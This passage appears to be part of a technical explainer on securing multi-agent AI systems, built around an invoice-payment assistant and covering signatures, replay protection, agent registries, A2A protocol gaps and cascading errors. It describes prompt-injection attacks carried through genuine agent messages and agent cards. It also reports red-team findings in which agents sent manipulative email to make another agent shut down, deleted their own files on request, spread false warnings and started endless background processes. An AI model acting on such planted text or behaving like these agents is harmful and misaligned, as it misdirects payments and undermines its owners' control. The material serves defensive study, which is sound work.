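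Mutual TLS covers only one connection at a time. The orchestrator connects to the broker, and the broker connects to the payer, so the payer authenticates only the broker and must rely on it to identify the original sender. Authentication also can't detect an attacker who has taken over the orchestrator, because that attacker has the orchestrator's key.

### Whether the order has changed

Someone who controls the broker could replace the supplier's account number with another. A digital signature makes this detectable. The orchestrator signs the message m with its private key k, and the payer's program checks the signature σ with the matching public key K:

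σ = Sign(k, m)  Verify(K, m, σ) = true or false

Changing a single character of m makes the signature check fail. The signature travels with the message, so it still identifies the original sender after the message has passed through a broker. A message authentication code (MAC) works similarly, but both sides use the same secret key. A MAC is faster to compute, but the payer could have produced it, so it would not prove to an auditor that the orchestrator had ordered the payment.

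The signature should cover everything that affects the meaning of the order:

m = (sender, recipient, order number, amount, account, nonce, expiry time)

If m leaves out the recipient, for example, an attacker could redirect the order to a different payer, and it would still pass the check. The nonce and expiry time protect against replay.

The program has to verify the signature before it adds the message to the payer's context, because a language model can't reliably check one by reading. Once added, the order is ordinary text in the context. A valid signature shows that the orchestrator's key signed exactly those words, but the orchestrator may have repeated a hostile instruction from the reader.

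### Whether the order is new

A signed order remains valid however many times it arrives, so if an attacker copies Monday's order and delivers it again on Tuesday, the payer may pay twice. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) includes delayed messages in its definition of a replay attack. An attacker might hold back a payment order until after the company has cancelled the purchase. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI07* describes a replay in which an old message restores access that its original sender no longer has.

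A nonce is a value that the sender uses only once. The payer's program keeps a set N of the nonces it has accepted and processes an order only if all three of these conditions hold:

Verify(K, m, σ) = true  nonce ∉ N  current time < expiry time

The expiry time limits how long an attacker can delay an order. It also lets the program delete old nonces, since an expired order would fail anyway. A shorter limit gives better protection but makes the program reject more legitimate messages that the broker delivers late. If the company runs several copies of the payer, they need to share N, or two copies could each accept the same order.

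Nonces do not prevent every double payment. If the payer's confirmation gets lost, the orchestrator may write a second order for the same invoice with a new nonce, and this order passes all three checks. The payer should also record that it has paid order 1183. This record also protects against the duplicates that some brokers produce in normal operation. None of this helps if an attacker blocks the order, so the orchestrator needs a time limit after which it alerts a person.

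### Who else can read the order

Without encryption, anyone on the network path can read the supplier's bank details and the price. They can also copy the order and replay it later, or use any access token it contains (data that grants its holder certain permissions). *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) criticises how A2A handles payment details and identity documents, and proposes seven changes, including short-lived tokens, which limit how long a thief can use a stolen one.

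TLS encrypts each connection, but the broker decrypts the message before passing it on. To hide the contents from the broker, the orchestrator can encrypt the order so that only the payer can decrypt it. An observer may still see which agents exchange messages and when, and encryption doesn't limit what the payer does with the information.

### Whether the payer is the real one

These protections work only if the orchestrator knows which key belongs to the payer. In a small system, the developer can write the keys into the configuration. In a larger one, agents often look each other up in a registry, which stores a descriptor for each agent, such as an A2A agent card, with its name, abilities and address.

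Sotiropoulos illustrates ASI07 with an attacker who registers a fake agent using a copy of a real agent's descriptor. The other agents accept the fake and send it messages, which lets the attacker intercept or modify privileged instructions. Snyk, a software security company, uses a similar weakness in a training exercise where the agent registry requires no signed descriptors or registration tokens. Agents in the fleet therefore accept a copy of their coordinator and start sending it status updates and requests.

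If the registry contains a fake payer, the orchestrator might send it correctly signed orders over an encrypted, mutually authenticated connection. The fake payer has no access to the company's payment tool, but it would learn every supplier's bank details and could confirm payments that nobody had made.

A verified registry accepts a descriptor only from someone who proves control of the identity in it. The orchestrator can also check the descriptor's signature against a key from a source it already trusts. This check fails if the attacker has changed the address in a copied descriptor. According to Sotiropoulos and colleagues, the internet company GoDaddy already runs a naming service for agents based on an OWASP proposal. But Sotiropoulos rates existing registries as strong on support for standards and weak on implementation.

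Verification also doesn't prevent an agent from registering under its own name and lying about what it can do. ERC-8004, a protocol for agent registries on blockchains, addresses this with separate registries for identities, reputations and independent assessments of performance. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined all the identity and reputation records on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Registrations greatly outnumbered genuine agents, and the registry for independent assessments had no confirmed deployment on any of the main networks.

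### Whether the order makes sense

An order can pass all these checks and still be for €42,000 instead of €4,200. The payer's program can catch this by comparing the order with the task. It checks whether order 1183 is still open, whether the amount matches the agreed price, and whether the account belongs to the supplier. This is the semantic validation in OWASP's definition. It also helps when two agents interpret the same message differently, another weakness in Snyk's exercise. An agent working in German might write "4.200" for four thousand two hundred, and one working in English might read it as four point two. Using fixed fields in messages removes much of this ambiguity.

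The comparison works only if the company's records are correct. If someone has already changed the supplier's account in the database, a fraudulent order will match. The payer's program also needs permission to read those records, which it didn't have in the original design. Ordinary code should compare the account numbers where possible because, unlike a language model, it can't be influenced by other text in the message.

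### What A2A requires

Version 1.0 of A2A, the first stable version, came out in March 2026, according to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). The specification distinguishes what implementers must, should and may do. The table draws on four accounts of these rules: Google's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, which predates version 1.0; AI Era's *A2A Protocol*, a wiki page that quotes the newer text; AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026); and *We Have All the Cards*, a study of agent cards by Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026).

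| Subject | What A2A requires | What it leaves to the implementer |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | HTTPS for all traffic in production | The version of TLS, within recommended limits |
| Identity of the agent receiving a request | Nothing mandatory | Whether to check its certificate, which A2A recommends |
| Identity of the agent making a request | Authentication by the method in the receiver's agent card | Whether the card specifies a method, and which one |
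| Access to tasks | A permission check on every operation | Who has which permissions |
| Origin of an agent card | Nothing mandatory | Whether to sign the card |

Without the certificate check, HTTPS hides the message from eavesdroppers but may deliver it to an impostor. The rule on requests is also weak. Servers must authenticate requests according to their own agent card, but the field that specifies how is one of the six optional fields among the card's 14. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues therefore describe authentication in A2A as optional.

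The Agentic AI Foundation points out that a request without a version header counts as version 0.3 of the protocol, not the latest. PointGuard AI lists forced downgrades among the ASI07 attacks, so developers who rely on features of version 1.0 should decide whether to accept requests that count as version 0.3 at all.

Implementers can add their own protections. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) reviews a list of controls for A2A that includes nonces with MACs to guard against replay, strict checks on message format, and hashes that reveal changes to an agent's results. The list covers only communication, not weaknesses in the models themselves.

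People working on agent identity disagree about whether this requires new protocols. *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, proposes building agent authentication from existing standards such as OAuth 2.0, which many websites use to grant limited access to an account. *InterSAGE* (2026) proposes a new protocol and argues that patching individual protocols can't close the gaps. For one company's invoice assistant, the existing methods should be enough, because the same developer controls both ends of every connection.

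### Eleven gaps in compliant systems

Turning on every optional protection does not prevent every attack. In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) looked for attacks that remain possible when all parties, including the attacker, follow the protocol's version 1.0 specification and use all its safeguards. With the help of language models, they converted the specification into 929 formal statements and combined these into a model with 37 states and 76 transitions. They then searched the model for sequences of permitted steps that violate one of the protocol's own security goals.

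They report eleven vulnerabilities, one of which concerns identity in a chain of agents. A2A messages do not contain the identity of the user or client, and each agent can identify only its immediate caller. Suppose the payer belongs to a payment company and passes part of its work to a bank's agent, which needs authorisation. The request travels back along the chain to the company's finance clerk, who sees it as coming from the orchestrator and can't tell which agent made it or why. If the clerk supplies a credential, a malicious agent in the middle could keep it and reuse it.

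The researchers propose a signed token that identifies the original user and every agent in the chain, and credentials that only their intended recipient can use. They also found that results sent in pieces lack integrity protection, and that tasks can wait forever for an answer because the protocol sets no time limit.

About a quarter of the candidates that the researchers' method flagged failed expert review. The baseline, Claude Opus 4.6 given the specification without the formal model, did much worse. It proposed nine attacks in two runs, and all nine broke a rule of the protocol. The researchers checked three of the eleven findings with separate formal models, and their proposed fixes removed the problem in those models. They reported the two they considered most severe to the A2A maintainers, who are working with them on changes.

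This analysis covered the specification, not running systems. Developers can close some of the gaps without waiting for a new version, for example by adding a time limit. But customers can't tell from a supplier's claim of A2A compliance whether the supplier has done so.

### Agent cards on the public web

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues requested an agent card from each of 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid ones. Two people independently judged the text of every card and agreed on 300. After discussing the other ten, they classified 282 cards as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious.

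The malicious card advertised an agent for analysing cryptocurrencies, and its description included an instruction that this agent "should be the top recommendation" for such work. An orchestrator that reads the card while choosing an agent might obey it, but the instruction is closer to aggressive advertising than to theft. The survey therefore found little sign of serious attacks through public agent cards.

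The labels describe only the text of the cards, so an agent with an honest-looking card could still misuse the data it receives. The survey also missed agents inside company networks. These may be much more common than public ones, given that the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* reports support from more than 150 organisations. The study does not report how many of the 310 cards were signed, which would have shown how widely developers use this optional protection.

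A signature would not have made the malicious card safe, because it identifies the publisher but does not show that the content is trustworthy. Lotfi and colleagues make the same objection about the skills an agent claims to have. An agent can identify itself truthfully, falsely claim expertise in payments, and then receive confidential invoices.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues therefore tested whether a language model could screen the cards before an orchestrator reads them. The model had no tools or memory, so a card that deceived it could do little direct harm. GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards, but also 14 benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28 and 129 benign cards, so it would be impractical as an automatic filter.

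Results were better when the researchers inserted known types of manipulation into 60 benign cards. GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of the 600 altered versions and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals. On 260 fully artificial cards, detection ranged from 92.3% for GPT-5.5 to 25.8% for Mistral Nemo, a small open model. The researchers did not test attackers who adapt their cards over time, which would probably lower these detection rates.

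### Counting the channels

The number of links between agents depends on the arrangement. With n agents in total, one of them an orchestrator that communicates separately with each of the others, there are:

n − 1 links

In a full peer network, each of the n agents has a link to n − 1 others. Multiplying these numbers counts every link twice, once from each end, so the total is:

n(n − 1)/2 links

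For the four agents in version B, the formulas give 3 links with an orchestrator and 6 in a full peer network. Version B uses an orchestrator, and each of its 3 links carries requests one way and replies the other, so there are 6 routes on which someone could forge or alter a message.

The number of agents also affects how many keys the company has to manage. If each pair of linked agents shares a secret key for MACs, a network of ten agents that are all linked to each other needs 45 keys. With digital signatures, it needs only ten key pairs, one for each agent.

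The broker's permissions determine which links actually exist, and these formulas describe only the intended ones. If the broker lets every agent publish to every queue, the reader can send an order directly to the payer, and version B has six links, not the three in its diagram. To keep the number at three, the company must restrict who can publish to each queue.

### Shared files and memory

Suppose the four agents in version B save their notes in one folder that all of them can read and change. Each agent can then write notes that any of the other three may read. This creates n(n − 1) one-way routes, or 12 for four agents, as many as in a full peer network. Neither formula includes these routes, because both count only direct links.

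A file can also outlast the agent that wrote it. An agent that starts next week may read today's notes, so counting the agents running at one time doesn't show how many could read a file. Expiry times are harder to use with files, which people often keep so that agents can reread them. The company can still give each agent its own folder, let other agents read only the folders they need, and require a signature on any file that could lead to a payment.

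In A2A, related tasks can carry the same context identifier, which lets an agent remember earlier parts of a conversation. Lotfi and colleagues found that the specification assigns no owner to this shared context. Another authenticated client that knows the identifier, even one unrelated to the first, can start a task in the same context, receive answers based on the first client's history and add false information to it. The researchers recommend that the server tie each context to the client that created it and reject any client the owner has not authorised.

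### Whether a single agent removes the risk

Version A has no messages between agents, so it isn't exposed to ASI07 as OWASP defines it. The company doesn't have to protect three links, manage the agents' keys or run a registry. But the agent still connects to the mailbox, the company's records and the payment service, and those connections need many of the same protections. The agent must reach the real payment service and not a copy, nobody should be able to change the account number in transit, and a repeated tool call must not pay the supplier twice.

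Tool descriptions can also mislead a model. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues conclude that eight of their ten types of agent-card manipulation apply directly to MCP, where an agent reads descriptions of tools instead of other agents. Lotfi and colleagues consider tools less risky in one respect, because an MCP server is subordinate to the program that uses it, whereas an A2A agent is an independent party whose inner workings are hidden. That distinction weakens when another company runs the tool. If the tool contains an agent of its own, the system again has a channel between agents.

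Authentication for tool connections has improved. *AgentRFC* (2026) notes that MCP added OAuth 2.0 in March 2025. The paper also describes a protocol that connects coding agents to text editors and lets them read and write files. That protocol's specification does not restrict which files an agent may change or require a check on what it writes, so a single agent with this connection could do considerable damage without communicating with another agent.

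Where the messages travel may matter more than how many agents there are. If all four agents in version B run inside one program, the orchestrator passes its order to the payer through the computer's memory. An attacker who can alter the order there has probably taken over the program already and can call the payment tool directly, so signatures between the agents would add little. If the agents run on separate machines, the order crosses the company's network and needs authentication, encryption and protection against replay. If the payer belongs to another company, the order crosses the internet, and the two companies also must agree on how to identify each other, replace stolen keys and handle disputed payments.

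If everything runs in one program, however, an attacker who takes over that program gets access to the mailbox, the records and the payment tool at once. To prevent this, the company would have to run the agents separately with different credentials, and the messages between them would then need protections that a single program does not need.

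## Hostile instructions carried by genuine messages

A signature on a payment order proves who sent it, but not that the sender had a good reason to send it. If a supplier's email misleads one of the agents, the company's own system can sign, encrypt and deliver a harmful order that passes every check on its origin.

OWASP covers this attack mainly under ASI01, the entry on attackers redirecting an agent's goals. Sotiropoulos lists other agents' output, along with PDFs and emails, among the places where an attacker can hide a new goal. OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten entries in its list, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*.

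### From the supplier's email to the payment

Suppose a thief has broken into the supplier's mailbox and sends the invoice for order 1183 from there. The email asks for the usual €4,200 but gives a new bank account. It tells whoever processes the invoice to use this account because the finance department has already approved the change. In version B, the attack could proceed as follows:

1. The reader summarises the email for the orchestrator. It gives the order number, the amount and the new account, and reports that finance has approved the change.
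2. The orchestrator asks the checker to compare these details with the company's records. The checker correctly replies that the price matches and the account does not.
3. The orchestrator now has a mismatch and, from the reader, an explanation for it. It orders the payer to send €4,200 to the new account.
4. The payer knows nothing about the invoice except what the order contains, so it pays.

The thief has not forged or altered any message between the agents. The attack could still fail, for example if the reader flags the request as suspicious or the orchestrator asks a person about the mismatch.

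*What Guides the Agent?*, a paper on tracing unauthorised actions back to the text that caused them, has a useful notation for this. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) treats an agent as "honest but vulnerable", meaning that it does not intentionally work against the user but may mistake outside text for an instruction. The paper writes the agent's tool call y as:

y = F(q, C)

Here q is the user's request, which the paper assumes is trustworthy, and C is material from outside, such as documents and tool results, which it assumes is not. In a chain of agents, these two categories no longer stay apart. The reader's report is part of C for the orchestrator, but the orchestrator's output becomes the request q for the payer:

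y(orchestrator) = F(q, C), where C includes the reader's report

y(payer) = F(y(orchestrator), C′)

The thief's text enters the system as untrusted material and reaches the payer as a trusted request. The attack works because agents trust each other's messages, summaries leave out where a claim came from, and the payer can make payments that the reader can't.

### Trust between agents

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tested whether language models would run a harmful command on a computer if another agent sent it. The agents had the same internal structure as in the paper's other experiments, which isolated the effect of trust between agents. The calling agent passed on the command without disguising it or giving a reason. Every model tested ran the command and still answered its ordinary task correctly, so the visible output gave no sign of the attack. The paper suggests that models apply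 different security rules to other agents than to people or external tools.

The 100% result probably overstates the danger for the invoice assistant. The receiving agents had access to a command line, so running commands for a peer was part of their normal work, and the calling agent passed on the harmful command unchanged. In version B, the reader and the orchestrator would both have to repeat the thief's claim in their own words. The models tested are also more than a year old.

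More recently, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested attacks on agents doing professional work. In the legal tasks, attackers planted a directive in a law firm's files and made it appear to come from a partner, and models treated it like a genuine one. The legal attacks used for comparison succeeded 3.6 times as often as attacks through web pages in finance tasks, which succeeded 18% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to how much authority the models gave each source. An order from an orchestrator looks more like a partner's directive than like a web page, so these results suggest that a payer would tend to obey it.

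However, the models differed widely. In 77.0% of 200 tasks with planted instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 silently ignored the instruction and completed the legitimate work. Gemini 3 Pro was the most vulnerable model in the legal tasks because it produced the requested document immediately, without checking anything.

A test of how much the source matters has to keep the attacker's words the same and change only how they arrive. *Same Payload, Different Channel* (2026) does this by presenting the same harmful action and justification once through a tool and once in a user's message. In one pair, the attacker tries to change the recipient of an email, and the researchers record whether the model uses the false address, keeps the correct one or warns the user. The same method could directly measure how much extra trust a model gives to a peer by comparing an order from an orchestrator with identical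 words in a supplier's email.

Some popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems rely on this trust. According to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, AutoGen assumes that agents interpret each other's language correctly, LangGraph assumes that the shared state conveys what was meant, and CrewAI assumes that task descriptions represent the subtask accurately. An attacker who controls one agent can exploit such assumptions by having it claim that it has already checked an action against company policy. The paper catalogues possible threats, so it doesn't show how often this succeeds.

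### Loss of provenance

Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from. The supplier's email contains a stranger's claim that the finance department has approved the new account, but the reader's report states this as fact, as though the reader had verified it. The missing provenance may be only a few words, such as "the email claims that", but the orchestrator cannot restore them because it never sees the email.

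The signature doesn't help, because it shows that the reader wrote the report but not that the claim came from the thief. If the orchestrator then repeats the claim to the payer, that message has the orchestrator's signature, and the claim is now two steps from its source.

People can make the same mistake. Sotiropoulos gives an example in which an AI assistant tells a finance employee that it has verified the policy requirements and that a supplier payment is safe. The assistant relied on a false entry that an attacker had planted in its memory. The employee, who like the payer receives a conclusion without the evidence behind it, approves a fraudulent payment.

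The reader could label each statement with its source, but a deceived reader might also get the label wrong. Labels added by ordinary program code would be more reliable. For example, the program that runs the reader could mark everything in the reader's report as coming from an outside email, whatever the reader writes.

### The confused deputy

Version B gives the mailbox to one agent, the reader, and the payment tool to another, the payer. The thief needs both the reader's exposure to outside text and the payer's permission to spend money, and the messages between the agents connect the two. This makes the payer the kind of confused deputy that the NCSC warns about.

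The orchestrator has no payment tool either, but it can in effect spend the company's money if the payer obeys all its orders. A list of each agent's tools would not show this. The company would also have to check which agents can give orders to the payer and which can influence those orders.

An agent can also gain permissions by accident. In Sotiropoulos's example for ASI03, OWASP's entry on identity and privilege abuse, a programming assistant holds a token that lets it change settings on GitHub, a website that stores software projects. During a handoff, the token leaks to an orchestrating agent with fewer permissions. An attacker then sends a crafted request to the orchestrating agent, which uses the token to delete a private project or make it public.

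The remedy in the GitHub example is to keep the token out of the handoff, since the orchestrating agent never needed it. This wouldn't work for the payer, which has to be able to send money. The company can limit the size of payments, but it also has to check whether each order is justified.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

The most detailed observations of agents misleading each other come from Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants, and ran four on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, with a command line, stored files and a memory that lasted between conversations. The agents could send email, talk to people and to each other on the chat service Discord, and edit the files that contained their own instructions.

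Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks using the agents and trying to make them misbehave. Each agent had an owner, and most attacks came from people who did not own the agent they targeted.

In one case, a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the document on the website that hosted it. The researcher later added "holidays" with special rules for how agents should behave. When the researcher told Ash to check which day it was, Ash followed the new rules and sent a manipulative email to another agent, Flux, to try to make Flux shut down. Ash also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned.

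When other agents asked about the constitution, Ash explained it and volunteered the link, although the researcher had not told it to share the link and the document contained no instruction to do so. This gave the researcher a possible way to influence a second agent, Jarvis, without contacting it.

All the weaknesses in version B are present here. Flux and Jarvis received genuine messages from Ash. Ash's memory contained the link but no warning that an outsider could change the text behind it. Ash could also remove people from the server, which the researcher could not do directly. But Shapira and colleagues describe only an attempt to shut Flux down, and although they show that the hostile instructions reached Jarvis, they don't report that Jarvis followed them.

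In another case, a researcher impersonated Ash's owner and told it that a named person was planning violence. Ash emailed the false warning to all its contacts. Anyone who checked the sender would have correctly found that the message came from Ash.

A warning can also get lost when an agent starts a new conversation. Ash refused a request from someone who had changed their Discord display name to the owner's, because the user ID was different. The same person then opened a private channel with Ash. Ash's context there contained no record of the earlier suspicion, and it accepted the false identity and deleted its own memory and configuration files at the person's request. The warning was lost between two contexts of the same agent, so this problem isn't unique to multi-agent designs.

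### An exchange that lasted nine days

Two agents can also keep messaging each other for days without any planted text. A researcher who owned neither agent asked Ash and Flux to reply to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The agents designed a protocol for coordinating, and Flux scheduled a task to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

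This averages fewer than 7,000 tokens a day, so the cost was small. More seriously, neither agent had a rule for when to stop, and each new message gave the other a reason to continue. Agents with expensive tools could waste much more in the same time.

This was the last of four attempts to create a loop. In the first, Ash monitored its files for about three minutes, found no further changes and stopped. In the second, it started two background programs that would run forever. In the third, Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and posted its source code publicly to compare the two. It resolved the confusion after about six minutes. Shapira and colleagues got the idea for these tests from what looked like a loop but was actually a person prompting the agents every few messages.

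### What a case study can establish

The agents also resisted some attacks. One researcher tried to make an agent publish a fake system announcement with hidden instructions for other agents to follow and pass on. The agent decoded the hidden text and refused to distribute it. It also refused when the researcher put similar instructions in an image, and it rejected more than 14 variations of an attack that used false markers of authority.

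Shapira and colleagues wanted to find out which failures are possible, not how often they occur, so a single successful attack is enough. They did not record every unsuccessful attempt, so dividing the successes by the published attempts would give a meaningless failure rate. They caution that an attack that failed in their tests might work in other conditions. Several researchers failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded.

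The setup also made some failures easier than they would be in a well-designed company system. The agents had unrestricted access to the command line, and the researchers placed no limits on their tools. People initiated most of the agents' actions, so the study is less informative about agents that work unsupervised. It also had no comparison group of agents that couldn't message each other, so it can't show whether messaging made the agents more dangerous overall.

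### Protocol pivoting

*Protocol Pivoting* (2026), a May preprint by the independent security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin, uses the term "protocol pivoting" for attacks that enter a system through one protocol and continue through another. It describes three forms. An attacker can start with a tool connected through MCP and exploit the trust between agents that communicate through A2A. They can also impersonate an agent over A2A to gain access to MCP tools, or plant text in one protocol that affects an agent's behaviour in another.

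A month later, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) described a chain that resembles the invoice attack. A planted instruction reaches an agent and makes it use an MCP tool on an internal service. The agent then delegates a task to a second agent, which inherits the first agent's trust. Finally, the second agent negotiates with an outside service under the first agent's identity. Syed presents the chain as a topic for further analysis and doesn't report testing it from start to finish. Syed did test a scanner for weaknesses in individual MCP servers, but only on systems built for the purpose.

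In October, several organisations confirmed part of the problem. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reported that five organisations had fixed flaws that Syed had pointed out to them: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the software company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang.

All five had the same type of flaw, server-side request forgery. An MCP server accepted an address from an agent and sent a request to it without checking where the address led. An attacker who influenced the agent could make the server contact internal systems that outsiders can't reach. Google's flaw scored 8.0 out of 10 for severity. JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching content. One checked addresses against a list of permitted domains, but according to Syed, the other fetched any address it received.

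Syed predicted in May that teams sharing no code or owner would make this mistake, and he regards the five cases as confirmation. The cases support his view that the problem is widespread among MCP servers, but they don't show that instructions spread from agent to agent, because a single agent connected to one of these servers would have created the same risk.

Some coverage blurred this distinction. iXBT's Russian report *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* presents the cases as attacks in which one agent passes a harmful instruction to another. But it reports an objection from Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec, who considers protocol pivoting essentially a kind of prompt injection.

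Vervier's objection convincingly describes how Syed's chain works. An agent follows planted text, and then a confused deputy uses its permissions on the attacker's behalf, which isn't a new kind of attack just because it has a new name. Syed's practical point still holds, though. A company may have one team that secures its tools and another that secures messages between agents, and neither may notice that text can pass between the tools and the messages.

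### The same email with one agent

In version A, one agent has access to both the supplier's email and the payment tool from the start. The thief has to mislead only that agent, and the attack needs no handoff. If the agent accepts the claim that finance has approved the new account, it can make the payment as its next action.

But version A also has advantages. No peer vouches for the claim, and the agent still has the original email in its context when it decides whether to pay. It can see that the only evidence of the approval is in the email that asks for the money. The agent may overlook this, but in version B the payer can't check.

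A simple calculation shows when the additional agents help. Let a be the probability that the agent in version A pays the thief. For version B, let r be the probability that the reader reports the false approval as a fact. Let o be the probability that the orchestrator then orders the payment, and p the probability that the payer then obeys. The probability that version B pays is:

P(B) = r × o × p

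Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.1. If r, o and p are each 0.3, P(B) is 0.027, and version B is almost four times safer than version A. If the orchestrator and the payer always trust what they receive, o and p are both 1, so P(B) equals r, or 0.3, and version B is three times as dangerous as version A. It is plausible that r is higher than a, because the reader only has to repeat a claim, whereas the agent in version A has to send money.

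Nobody has measured these probabilities for an invoice assistant, but the formula shows that extra agents reduce the risk only if they sometimes stop a bad request.

A receiver is most likely to stop a bad request if it has information that didn't come from the sender. The checker reads the account number in the company's own records, but the payer in version B has only what the sender gave it, so it can only judge whether the order looks plausible.

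Two cases from Shapira and colleagues illustrate the difference. In one, a researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Mira moved it and Doug refused. When the agents later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug recognised the request and warned Mira that it looked like manipulation. Mira agreed to refuse such requests in future. Doug could help because it had dealt with the researcher itself and didn't depend on Mira's account, but its warning came after Mira had already moved the file.

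In the other case, someone emailed both agents, claiming to be their owner and saying an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Doug and Mira correctly rejected the email and congratulated each other on catching it. But they had confirmed the owner's identity by asking through that same Discord account. If an impostor had controlled the account, both agents would have made the same mistake, and their agreement would have made the false answer look more certain.

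Even if the invoice assistant's checker reports that the account doesn't match, the independent check can fail to stop the payment if the orchestrator is allowed to accept the reader's explanation. Semantic validation by ordinary code would block the payment whatever the thief claims about the finance department, and it would protect the payment tool equally well in version A.

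## How one error spreads through linked agents

In the invoice example, the thief's claim reached the payer because each agent relied on the one before it. An accidental error can spread the same way. If the reader misreads €4,200 as €42,000, the orchestrator receives the wrong amount in a genuine message and may act on it.

ASI08 covers both cases because it concerns how a fault spreads, not how it starts. According to the OWASP wording in Adversa AI's *Cascading failures in agentic AI*, a fault can spread "across agents, sessions, or workflows". Snyk's *Cascading Failures* explains that a fault confined to one agent or one input usually belongs under another entry, such as poisoned memory or spoofed messages.

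Tests that cover only attacks miss the cascades that begin with a mistake. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compiles 487 public disclosures about AI agents. Of these, 92 describe safety failures that occurred without an adversary, and 87 of those failures did real harm. The registry can't show how common such failures are, because it contains only what people disclosed. An attacker triggers all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a set of tests for planted instructions, so a system could pass them all and still spread its own mistakes.

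### A false alert

Sotiropoulos illustrates ASI08 with a group of agents that defend a computer network. A detection agent mistakes harmless traffic for a coordinated attack, either because it hallucinated the threat or because someone planted a false alert. The other agents treat the alert as authoritative and automatically shut down services and isolate parts of the network, causing an outage.

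His general explanation of ASI08 largely repeats his text for ASI06, which covers false information in an agent's memory. False information is one way a cascade can start, but it doesn't explain why the other agents accept the error. Snyk attributes this to agents treating delegation as authorisation. If a planning agent has the authority to propose an action, the agent that carries it out also treats the reasons for it as correct. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes the effect as an error that gains authority each time an agent relays it.

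Snyk illustrates this with an invented scenario in which four agents manage a company's cloud servers. After a software update, a data source reports that the servers are 3% to 8% busy when they are really 30% to 80% busy. The planning agent concludes that the company has far too many servers, saves this conclusion in its memory and proposes cuts. The plan is approved automatically under a policy for "low-risk" changes, without a person reading it. The deployment agent makes the cuts, and the security agent finds no rule against them.

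The monitoring agent then sees fewer alerts, because the overloaded services can no longer send them, and reports success. The planning agent takes the report as confirmation and cuts further, until customers' applications fail. Every agent has done its own job correctly, but none has compared the original figure with another source. After engineers restore the servers, the planning agent's memory still records the cuts as a success, so it would propose them again.

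An omission can spread between agents, just as a false statement can. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines agent-written code that passed its tests despite containing security flaws. In some multi-agent systems, the plan left out a security requirement, and later agents built the software without it. The multi-agent systems more often introduced new flaws, which fits the larger amount of material they produced. Single agents more often attempted a defence and got it wrong.

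### One agent with a lasting memory

An error can cascade within a single agent. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents that search for information in repeated steps, notes that each action depends on the accumulated history, so an early mistake becomes part of the basis for every later action. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) describes chain reactions across one agent's planning, memory and actions, and warns that a temporary error in saved data can affect later sessions.

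Suppose the agent in version A keeps notes between invoices. It accepts the thief's email and writes down that the supplier has a new bank account. When the next invoice arrives, the agent's new context contains the note but not the email. Version A then loses the advantage of seeing where the claim came from, and it may pay the thief every month.

The company can prevent a mistake on one invoice from affecting the next by having the agent start each invoice with an empty context and letting it read the company's records but not change them. The same precautions would help version B.

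### How often a chain of steps fails

The following numbers are invented, but they show how small error rates add up. Suppose an invoice takes four steps: reading the email, checking the records, deciding whether to pay, and paying. Each step goes wrong 5% of the time, and one error is enough to spoil the result. The probability of failure is:

1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%

The result is the same whether one agent performs the four steps or four agents perform one each. But four agents in a line also need three handoffs. If each handoff loses or distorts something important 2% of the time, the probability becomes:

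1 − 0.95⁴ × 0.98³ = 23.3%

Version B would do worse than a simple line because all its messages pass through the orchestrator. With six messages per invoice and the same 2% error rate for each, it would fail 27.8% of the time.

Now suppose a check after every step and every handoff catches and corrects 70% of the errors. The remaining error rate is 1.5% per step and 0.6% per handoff:

| | One agent, four steps | Four agents in a line, four steps and three handoffs |
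|---|---|---|
| No checks | 18.5% | 23.3% |
| A check after every step and handoff | 5.9% | 7.6% |

In this example, the quality of the individual steps matters more than the handoffs. Removing all three handoffs lowers the failure rate from 23.3% to 18.5%, while keeping them but halving each step's error rate lowers it to 14.9%. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise argues that fewer errors spread when individual agents are more reliable.

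If a single check on the finished result also caught 70% of failures, it would leave failure rates of 5.6% and 7.0%, about the same as the repeated checks. But the final checker would have to recognise mistakes from any step, and when the task is paying an invoice, it would run after the payment. A single check is most useful just before the payer calls the payment tool.

### Shared models and shared data

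These calculations assume that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one step does not change the chance of a mistake in another. Agents that use the same language model probably violate this assumption, because they tend to misunderstand the same things.

For a chain without checks, this can lower the failure rate. In the extreme case, an unusual invoice confuses the model at all four steps and every other invoice causes no trouble. The chain then fails on 5% of invoices instead of 18.5%.

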